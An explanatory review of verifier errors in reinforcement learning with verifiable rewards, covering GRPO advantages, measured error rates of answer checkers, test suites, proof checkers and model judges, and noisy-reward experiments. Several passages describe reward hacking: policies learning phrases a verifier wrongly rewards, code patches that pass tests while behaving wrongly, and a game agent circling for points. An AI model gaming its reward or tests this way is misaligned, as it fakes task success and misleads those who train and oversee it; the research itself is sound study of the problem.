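# Verifier quality in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: rewarding wrong solutions and suppressing exploration

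## How a verifier supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to language models on tasks where a program can check the result. The model writes a solution to a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic verifier accepts or rejects it, and the training algorithm makes similar solutions more likely if the verifier accepted it. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, code and science, and have begun to extend it to medicine and open-ended writing, where checking is harder.

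The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. It kept the usual set-up for learning from human preferences but replaced the learned preference model with a function that checks answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then made the approach widely known. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with rule-based rewards, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

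In RLVR, everything a model learns depends on the verifier's decisions. A verifier can accept a wrong solution, which training reinforces, or reject a correct one, which training discourages or ignores. It is still unclear how much these errors limit RLVR compared with a weak starting model or too little computing power.

### The training loop for one prompt

The language model in training, called the policy, writes several independent responses to a prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16, with 32 prompts in each training step. The verifier gives every rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, then converts rewards into advantages. An advantage is the distance of a rollout's reward from its group's average,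 in standard deviations:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose a group has 8 rollouts and the verifier accepts 3. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77.

The last step is to update the model. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form, in which each rollout moves the model's parameters in the direction that would make that rollout more probable, weighted by its advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction. DeepSeek-AI added a limit on how much one update can gain from a change in a rollout's probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

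The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so sound steps in a rejected solution become less likely along with the faulty ones, and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer becomes more likely. The advantage also depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in the group. If the verifier accepts only 1 rollout in 8, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65; if it accepts 7, each of them gets +0.38. A rare acceptance on a hard prompt therefore changes the model most, whether or not the verifier was right to accept the solution. When the verifier rejects or accepts the whole group, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

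One wrong verdict also changes the advantages of the other rollouts. Suppose one of the 5 rejected rollouts above was correct. The right verdict would have split the group 4 to 4 and given that rollout an advantage of +1.00. Instead, it receives −0.77, and the 3 accepted rollouts each receive +1.29 rather than +1.00.

RLVR does not require GRPO. *Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and compares each response's reward with that estimate. The verifier supplies the reward in both algorithms.

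### What a verifier compares a response with

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, classifies verifiers by what they compare a response with.

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it matches an answer key, using string rules, numerical tolerances or symbolic algebra. For the school-level problems of GSM8K, the *Tulu 3* checker took the last number in the response and compared it with the key. DeepSeek-AI required the model to put its final answer in a box so that a program could find it. A checker that compares strings of characters will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different, even though they are equal. *Tulu 3* also used small programs that check, without an answer key, whether a response obeys a constraint stated in the prompt.

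A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with the expected results, but it doesn't check anything the tests leave out. A proof checker, such as the one in the Lean language, checks every step of a proof and can certify that the proof establishes a given formal statement. As Gupta and Joshi point out, however, it cannot certify that the statement captures the intended problem.

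A model judge is a language model used as the verifier. When it has a reference answer, it mainly has to check whether the solution's answer means the same thing. Without one, it has to evaluate the solution itself, which may be about as hard as solving the problem. For tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice or creative writing, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. A rubric can fail even when the judge applies it perfectly, because its criteria may be wrong.

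A verifier compares a response with a stand-in for correctness, such as an answer key, tests, a formal statement, or a list of criteria. Errors can come from the stand-in or from the comparison. Gupta and Joshi add that errors can also arise when the policy has access that lets it alter the verifier or its surroundings. They also note that what counts as an error depends on the intended task. For example, if a checker looks only at final answers and accepts a lucky guess, that is an error only if the designer wants valid reasoning.

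### Why rule checks displaced learned reward models

Before RLVR, the standard way to reward a language model was to train a second model on human comparisons of responses and use its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises such a score. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparison data reduced the effect.

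Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since put a limit on the gain. In their model, the attainable improvement grows with the square root of either the distance the policy may move from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, further optimisation brings no improvement unless the reward itself gets better. That takes many more comparisons, since squaring their number raises the limit by only about 40%.

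DeepSeek-AI said it avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates training. Its run with rule-based rewards lasted 10,400 steps. When it later trained the full DeepSeek-R1 for general helpfulness, where it had no rule to apply, it used learned preference rewards only for the final 400 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the intended task.

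In a more direct comparison on GSM8K, *Tulu 3* found that the checker's reward alone worked better than the same reward with a reward model's score added. But even with verifiable rewards, average scores across all evaluations tended to drop as the models moved further from their starting point.

Theoretical results give little hope of ruling out reward hacking altogether. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it does half the good. They prove that, when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a stand-in is unhackable only if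 it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. This standard is strict, as they acknowledge, because it counts any pair of policies on which the two rewards disagree, even pairs that no training run would visit. The result means that a verifier can't be assumed safe to optimise just because it is nearly right. Whether training will find the disagreement is an empirical question.

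### Measuring the two errors

The table sets out the four possible outcomes, with counts for an invented batch of 1,000 rollouts of which 100 are right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | True positive (80) | False negative (20) |
| Solution is wrong | False positive (90) | True negative (810) |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of right solutions that it rejects, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of right solutions that it accepts, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

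A verifier that rejects nine in ten wrong solutions can thus still give more than half of its rewards to wrong solutions, because wrong solutions are so common. Its precision depends on how often the policy is already right. The same verifier would have a precision of 89% if half the solutions were right, and 7.5% if 1% were right. To reach 90% precision in the batch above with the same false-negative rate, it would need a false-positive rate just under 1%. For a given false-positive rate, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is highest on hard prompts, where a model has the most to learn.

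Youden's J equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. It runs from 1 for a perfect verifier through 0 for an uninformative one to −1 for one that is always wrong. In the example, J is 0.7, although precision is only 47%. A right solution earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, and the gap between them is J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the learning signal comes from this gap. In a large group with this mix, right solutions would have an average advantage of about +1.68 and wrong ones about −0.19. Wrong solutions therefore lose probability on average, even though they receive most of the rewards. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the sign of J alone determines whether the model learns or unlearns.

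However, J doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones. It is also 0.7 for a lenient verifier that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects no right ones, and for a strict verifier that accepts no wrong solutions and rejects 30% of right ones. In the batch above, the lenient verifier would have a precision of 27% and the strict one 100%.

### Random and systematic errors

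Averages over all wrong solutions are a good guide only if the verifier's errors are spread evenly among them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. It is systematic if it depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a keyword, an output format or a near miss in the final number.

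Random errors have no pattern for the policy to learn, so their rates stay constant throughout training. The rates of systematic errors can change, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, a verifier might accept any response containing a certain phrase. If the policy rarely writes the phrase, the false-positive rate starts near zero. Each wrong solution that contains the phrase earns a reward, so the phrase becomes more common and the rate rises. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

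A deterministic checker always gives the same verdict on the same response to the same prompt, so strictly speaking, all its mistakes are systematic. Treating them as random is a modelling assumption, which is convenient because experimenters can add random error to a good verifier by flipping its verdicts at a chosen rate. The assumption describes a real verifier less well if the policy can find a pattern in the mistakes.

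Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues drew this distinction before RLVR, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They observed that most reinforcement learning methods tolerate noisy rewards, but that corrupt rewards are harder to handle because they may be wrong even on average. In their example, a player trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, collecting points endlessly by hitting the same targets, and lost every race.

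They also proved that no method can cope with arbitrary corruption. For any environment, one can construct another in which the true reward is reversed and the corruption exactly cancels the reversal, so the learner observes the same rewards in both. A method that does well in one therefore does badly in the other, and the learner cannot work out from the observed rewards which one it is in. In RLVR, this means that detecting a verifier's errors requires trusted information beyond the verifier's own verdicts. Egashira and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on arithmetic, where they could calculate the oracle reward, the one a perfect judge would give, alongside the verifier's reward.

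### Three claims about verifier quality

"Verifier quality limits RLVR" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The mildest claim about verifier errors is that they only slow learning. On this view, a model trained with a flawed verifier would eventually become as good as one trained with a perfect verifier, so more training would make up for the errors. A stronger claim is that errors leave the model permanently worse, however long it trains. Testing which claim holds requires training until the learning curves flatten and measuring performance with a score that doesn't come from the verifier used in training.

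The broadest claim about verifiers concerns which tasks developers can train AI on at all. Its best-known statement is the "verifier's law" in Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Developers can sometimes create these conditions by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

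Only the condition about noise concerns verifier errors as defined above. The others concern agreement, the time and resources needed for checking, and the fineness of the score, and they can limit training even when the verifier makes no errors. DeepSeek-AI, for example, did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, saying that evaluations took too long. Wei's main evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei remarks, benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks.

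There seems to be a gap like the one the law predicts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced in their tests. But besides lacking a checker, open-ended tasks are longer and messier than verifiable ones, and a system may fail at them because it lacks skills that rewards on single problems would not build.

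*DeepSeek-R1* names three ingredients for reasoning by reinforcement learning: hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. Rad and colleagues add a limit that applies even with a perfect verifier. In their model, if the policy never produces a right solution to a prompt, the reward has nothing to amplify. Showing that the verifier is the limiting factor requires improving it while holding these other factors fixed, and finding that the trained model improves as a result.

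## What real verifiers get wrong, and how often

Researchers have measured verifiers' errors by checking their verdicts against human labels, a reference program, a machine-checked proof, or solutions that are right or wrong by construction. The choice of standard can change the measured error rate as much as the choice of verifier does. Most published rates also describe a fixed set of solutions, whereas a model's solutions change during training.

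### Answer checkers

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured this without human labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as putting a full stop after 1/2 or writing the fraction with a different command in LaTeX, the notation models use for formulas. A checker that rejects the rewritten answer has made a false negative. Adding 1 to a whole-number answer makes it wrong, so accepting the result is a false positive. The test covers only the comparison between answers, so it would not detect an error in the reference answer itself.

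Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two of the configurations are settings of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library.

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String clean-up and comparison, from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation, then fractions against decimals |
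| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes or unreadable input; every verdict it did return was right |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a developer who changes one setting may be training on quite different rewards. Both settings rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it. The percentages aren't error rates for training, because models don't produce all these variants equally often. Each configuration was also scored only on the answer forms it claims to handle, so the sets of rewrites differ somewhat between configurations.

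Verifiers also reject correct answers in real model outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that rule checkers in a study by Huang and colleagues had an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 in mathematics but only 0.35 to 0.58 in general science. They also cite TinyV, a project on false negatives, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, could be much lower or higher, depending on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

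Accuracy also depends on the type of answer. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had people label 2,000 solutions, half of them correct. Math-Verify matched the labels on 85.6% of numerical answers and 75.6% of algebraic expressions, but on only 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of free text, where guessing would score 50%.

An answer checker can also accept wrong answers. The three-stage comparison in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. It therefore accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when the reference was smaller. Overall it accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one test cases, which is simply the share whose reference was at least 10,000.

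The rollouts in a group answer the same prompt and often write the answer in the same form, so one gap in a checker's rules can affect all of them. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts and estimated a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group. By the standard formula for clustered samples, a group of eight carries about as much information about the verifier's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent responses. The correlation was 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for roots, but near zero for answers with units and 0.09 for answers with stray whitespace. Whitespace and punctuation, which caused most of the failures in the rewriting audit, therefore seem to contribute little to the clustering.

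The 0.53 figure may well overstate the problem. As Xin acknowledges, a hard prompt can raise the error rate of all eight responses even if their errors are not otherwise linked. The calculation also used the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys rather than human labels, so some of the clustering may come from the model's mistakes instead of the checkers'.

### Test suites

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave an early demonstration using HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. It introduced EvalPlus, a tool that generates additional tests, and found wrong programs that HumanEval had accepted. With 80 times as many tests, pass@k (the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts) fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k, according to Gupta and Joshi. But extended tests can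 also be wrong. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, some programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and inspection showed that only about half of these were really wrong.

Tests for larger software leave more unchecked. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes a patch (a set of code changes) to fix a reported problem in a real project, and the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks had tests that accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Of 49 tasks, 22.4% accepted such a patch from Claude Sonnet 4, and an average of 57.8% accepted one from the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted such a patch.

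These figures are shares of tasks with at least one known loophole, so they give little information about how often an ordinary wrong patch passes. They also depend on what counts as wrong, since a patch that differs from the reference fix may be a valid alternative. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the problem report count, the two SWE-bench rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Both attackers could also see part of the reference fix, which a model in training could not. Without that access, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

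For training, the more relevant number is the share of rewarded patches that are wrong. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the problem report, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. That estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how many reviewers had to agree. In R2E-Gym's training data, the share judged wrong was 5.4%. By these verdicts, which no human checked, precision was about 90% to 95%. It was slightly higher over all accepted patches, because the samples left out patches identical to the reference fix.

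Other methods produce very different estimates. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong, whereas an auditing method called TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits covered different models and attempts. Rajan also required an observed difference on a stated requirement and three model verdicts against the patch, so 0.9% is a lower bound. Even with these differences, the gap is too large to tell what the true rate is.

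Test suites sometimes reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks. Rajan also asked a model to write extra tests to block incorrect patches, and 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Some of these had trivial faults, such as importing a file from the wrong place, and one contradicted the documented behaviour of the function it tested.

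### Proof checkers

A proof checker's verdict is reliable only if the problem was translated correctly into a formal statement, and translations often go wrong. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and obtained 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they had mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem or contradictory assumptions.

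Neither number is an error rate. Several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and 199 of the 398 proven defects concern unproved axioms in one benchmark. The checks also miss any mistranslation that produces a theorem that looks sensible.

Some errors in translating problems into Lean come from its conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. A translator who forgets this can change the meaning of a problem without seeing an error message. Other translations leave out an assumption or half of the question.

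A bad translation of a problem into a formal statement can make the verifier too strict or too lenient. If the formal statement is false, every attempt fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements on which two theorem-proving models had scored zero, and one model then solved 3 of them and the other solved 2. If the statement is too weak, an easy proof passes. Harmonic's Aristotle system proved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the trivial proof appeared.

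Software can also fail outside Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one search command report success without an ordinary kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three supposed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, that were affected by this bug.

### Model judges

A strong general model is usually a good judge when it has a reference answer. Yan and colleagues had people label 2,000 solutions, and GPT-4o judged 93.2% of them correctly, while the best model reached 95.9%. They also built a harder set of 1,000 solutions from cases where five strong judges had split three to two. People labelled 709 of these wrong and 291 right, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and the best systems 87.9%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, made 434 mistakes.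 Only 291 solutions were right, so in at least 143 of those mistakes it failed to reject a wrong solution.

Yan and colleagues say the hard set has a surplus of wrong solutions because larger models tend to accept them. That is plausible, but the surplus also depends on how many wrong solutions the judges received, so it can't be turned into a false-positive rate.

A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with one model's responses and expert labels. Verifiers trained for the task were the most accurate, reaching 96.5% in chemistry, but they tended to miss correct answers in unfamiliar forms. General models recognised more of the correct answers but were more likely to accept wrong ones.

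Gupta and Joshi cite some verifiers that lean strongly towards accepting answers and others that lean strongly towards rejecting them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a language-model verifier produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule checker produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Judges that score medical answers against rubrics also lean towards accepting. But AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong responses in its test were artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes. Even so, the result shows that a model-based verifier can err mostly by rejecting right answers.

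### Wrong reference answers

If an answer key is wrong, even a faultless comparison rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong one that matches the key. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions. In one sample of Text2SQL, where a model turns questions into database queries, 62% of the items had annotation errors.

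Checkers also mark right answers wrong. Zhu and Kang tried to collect wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of them were right. The reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

Sometimes the problem or its reference solution is faulty. ProverBench, one of the Lean benchmarks, includes an equation whose stated solution has two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation into Lean produces a false theorem. In Rajan's audit of training data, 15 patches differed from the reference fix because they followed the problem report more closely than the reference did. An audit that treated the reference as correct would have counted these patches as the verifier's false positives.

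### How errors shift as the policy improves

A verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without seeing a reference answer. They used Math-Verify, with a language model as a second check, to decide which solutions were correct. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models' solutions contain contradictions and arithmetic slips, which a judge can spot. A strong model that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks sound.

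Such a shift can be hard to see from precision alone. Suppose the judge accepts every right solution, and the weak solver is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%. Precision then rises from 57% to 83%, but only because the strong solver makes fewer mistakes. Youden's J falls from 0.68 to 0.17, and the difference in average reward between right and wrong solutions falls with it.

False negatives are more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in data from Zhou and colleagues, judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often work out their own answer and compare the solution against it, and on hard problems their answer is more often wrong. The judge had made such an error in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. A judge with a reference answer has less need to solve the problem, so it should make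 fewer false rejections of this kind.

These results compare different models at one moment, and nobody seems to have tracked the same rates for one policy during training. Rule checkers would be expected to reject more correct answers as the policy improves, because Huang and colleagues found that stronger models write correct answers in more varied forms, which raises the false-negative rate.

### What decides the direction of error

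Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. The audits mostly support this. A string comparison rejects right answers that are written differently from the reference, and a test suite accepts wrong programs because it omits most of the inputs a correct program must handle. But an answer checker with a loose numerical tolerance accepts 10,001 for 10,000, and a test that checks for one particular implementation detail rejects valid alternatives.

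The effect of who wrote the check is less clear. Most of the model-written tests in Rajan's audit were faulty, but *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports much better results with model-written checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples in algebra and number theory. One of the researchers independently judged 177 outputs, 101 accepted by the programs and 76 rejected, and traced no error to a faulty program. A sample of that size could easily miss a true error rate of 1% or 2%, but not one of 61.9%. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A program can calculate whether a counterexample meets the stated conditions, while whoever writes a test for a software patch has to know how a large project is supposed to behave.

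## What random errors do to learning

Most audited verifiers accept right solutions far more often than wrong ones. On MATH-500, the error rates Gupta and Joshi cite give a Youden's J of 0.90 for a rule checker and 0.50 for a language-model verifier. If those errors were random, theory predicts that training with either verifier would be slower than with a perfect one but would eventually produce an equally good model. Experiments support part of this prediction but also show that it depends on conditions real training often doesn't meet.

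### From error rates to the learning signal

With random errors, a right response earns one minus the false-negative rate (FNR) on average, a wrong one earns the false-positive rate (FPR), and the gap between them is J. If a policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability p, its average reward is

q = (1 − FNR) − J·p

and because each reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

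Subtracting the group's average leaves this gap at J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ, so the gap in advantage is J/σ. For a verifier with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, and a policy that is right 10% of the time, this gap is 0.7 / 0.376 = 1.86. With a perfect verifier, it would be 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

Rad and colleagues worked out what this gap does to the policy. They describe the policy by the log-odds of a wrong response, log(p / (1 − p)). A wrong rollout moves the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and a right rollout moves them by its advantage times −p. Wrong rollouts occur with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average movement is −p(1 − p)·J/σ. Converting from log-odds back to probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), which gives

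dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate.

Every factor except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above zero, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts. If J is below zero, the share of wrong responses rises with more training until the policy is always wrong.

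A policy can usually solve a prompt in several ways and fail in several ways. Accounting for this adds a factor to the equation that changes the speed of learning but not its direction. The equation then also predicts that, even with a perfect verifier, the policy will settle on a single way of solving each prompt, the one it favoured at the start.

### Why noise costs most near the ceiling

Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that it changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. As a rule of thumb, they say training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

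The slowdown, however, varies with the share of responses that are wrong. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) showed in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply GRPO's average update by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. For the verifier above, learning runs at about 70% of its clean speed when half the responses are wrong, 56% when nine in ten are, and 17% when only 1 in 100 is.

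False negatives cause this late slowdown. If the verifier never rejects a right response, a policy that is nearly always right gets nearly identical rewards, so their standard deviation shrinks towards zero. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which gives the rare rejected response a very large negative advantage. If the verifier rejects even a few right responses, the rewards always vary, so the standard deviation stays above a minimum and GRPO no longer magnifies the penalty on rare mistakes. The share of wrong responses then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². Reaching 0.1% wrong therefore takes ten times as much training as reaching 1%, rather than about three times as much. False positives alone leave the 1/t² decay in place.

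Developers can keep training away from this region by choosing harder prompts. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a training stage with 400 adjustable problem generators, each starting at a difficulty where the model solves about half the problems. The difficulty rises when the model solves more than 70% at the current setting. They did this because easy problems produce mostly accepted groups, which teach little even with a perfect verifier. By the calculation above, a given rate of false negatives also slows learning most on easy problems.

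### What "rate, not fate" assumes

The result depends on four main assumptions. The errors must be random. Training must continue for as long as it takes. The policy must produce some right responses at the start, since under the equation p does not change when it is exactly 1. Training must also not use a KL penalty, the standard penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

With a KL penalty, the policy stops improving where the gain in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for moving further from the reference model. Random errors weaken the reward signal, which moves that point back towards the reference model and lowers final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that final accuracy is strictly lower under random errors, though their formula suggests that the loss can be small. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the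 verifier has an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 40%, the policy ends up right about 98% of the time, compared with almost always under an error-free verifier. With a weight of 0.01, the difference practically disappears.

The equation also describes one prompt at a time and doesn't predict whether the policy gets better at problems it hasn't trained on. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the tests' verdicts at chosen rates. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times. Accuracy on new problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with unflipped verdicts, to 18.6% at J = 0.7, and to 16.0% or 14.6% at J = 0.3, depending on which kind of error the verifier made. At J = 0 it was 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.2%.

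The change of direction at zero is therefore well supported, at least for this model and task. Equal endpoints are not, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with accuracy still rising, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much larger than the gain at J = 0.3, although the signal was only a third as strong. Rad and colleagues suspect that some responses grew too long and received a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives.

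### Experiments with flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could still learn when many of its rewards were wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO and no KL penalty, and reversed the rewards of all four rollouts for a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% of questions reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

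Another of their experiments makes this result less impressive. They rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require any information about which answers were right. Accuracy with correct rewards was less than 6 points higher, and reversing 40% of those rewards lowered it by almost 4 points.

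Tolerance also varied between models. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues concluded that only models with strong reasoning ability tolerate this much noise.

Whether the errors affect whole groups or single responses seems to matter too. Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would only slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared the two and found the opposite. They trained models on MBPP, where each problem has three tests and the reward is the share of tests passed, and flipped 10% of the outcomes in four ways. The table shows the best reward each model reached on 90 held-out problems, measured with correct verdicts.

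| What each flip reverses | GLM4 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct verdicts) | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| Every test, for the whole group | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.893 |
| Every test, for one rollout | 0.866 | 0.864 |
| One test, for one rollout | 0.875 | 0.854 |

Group-level flips lowered performance by about 1 point and flips within a group lowered it by 3 to 5, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. The average reward for a response of given quality is the same in all four cases, so J can't explain the difference. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens in 10% of groups, the correct advantages outweigh the reversed ones nine to one, and the average update is 80% as large as it would be without flips.

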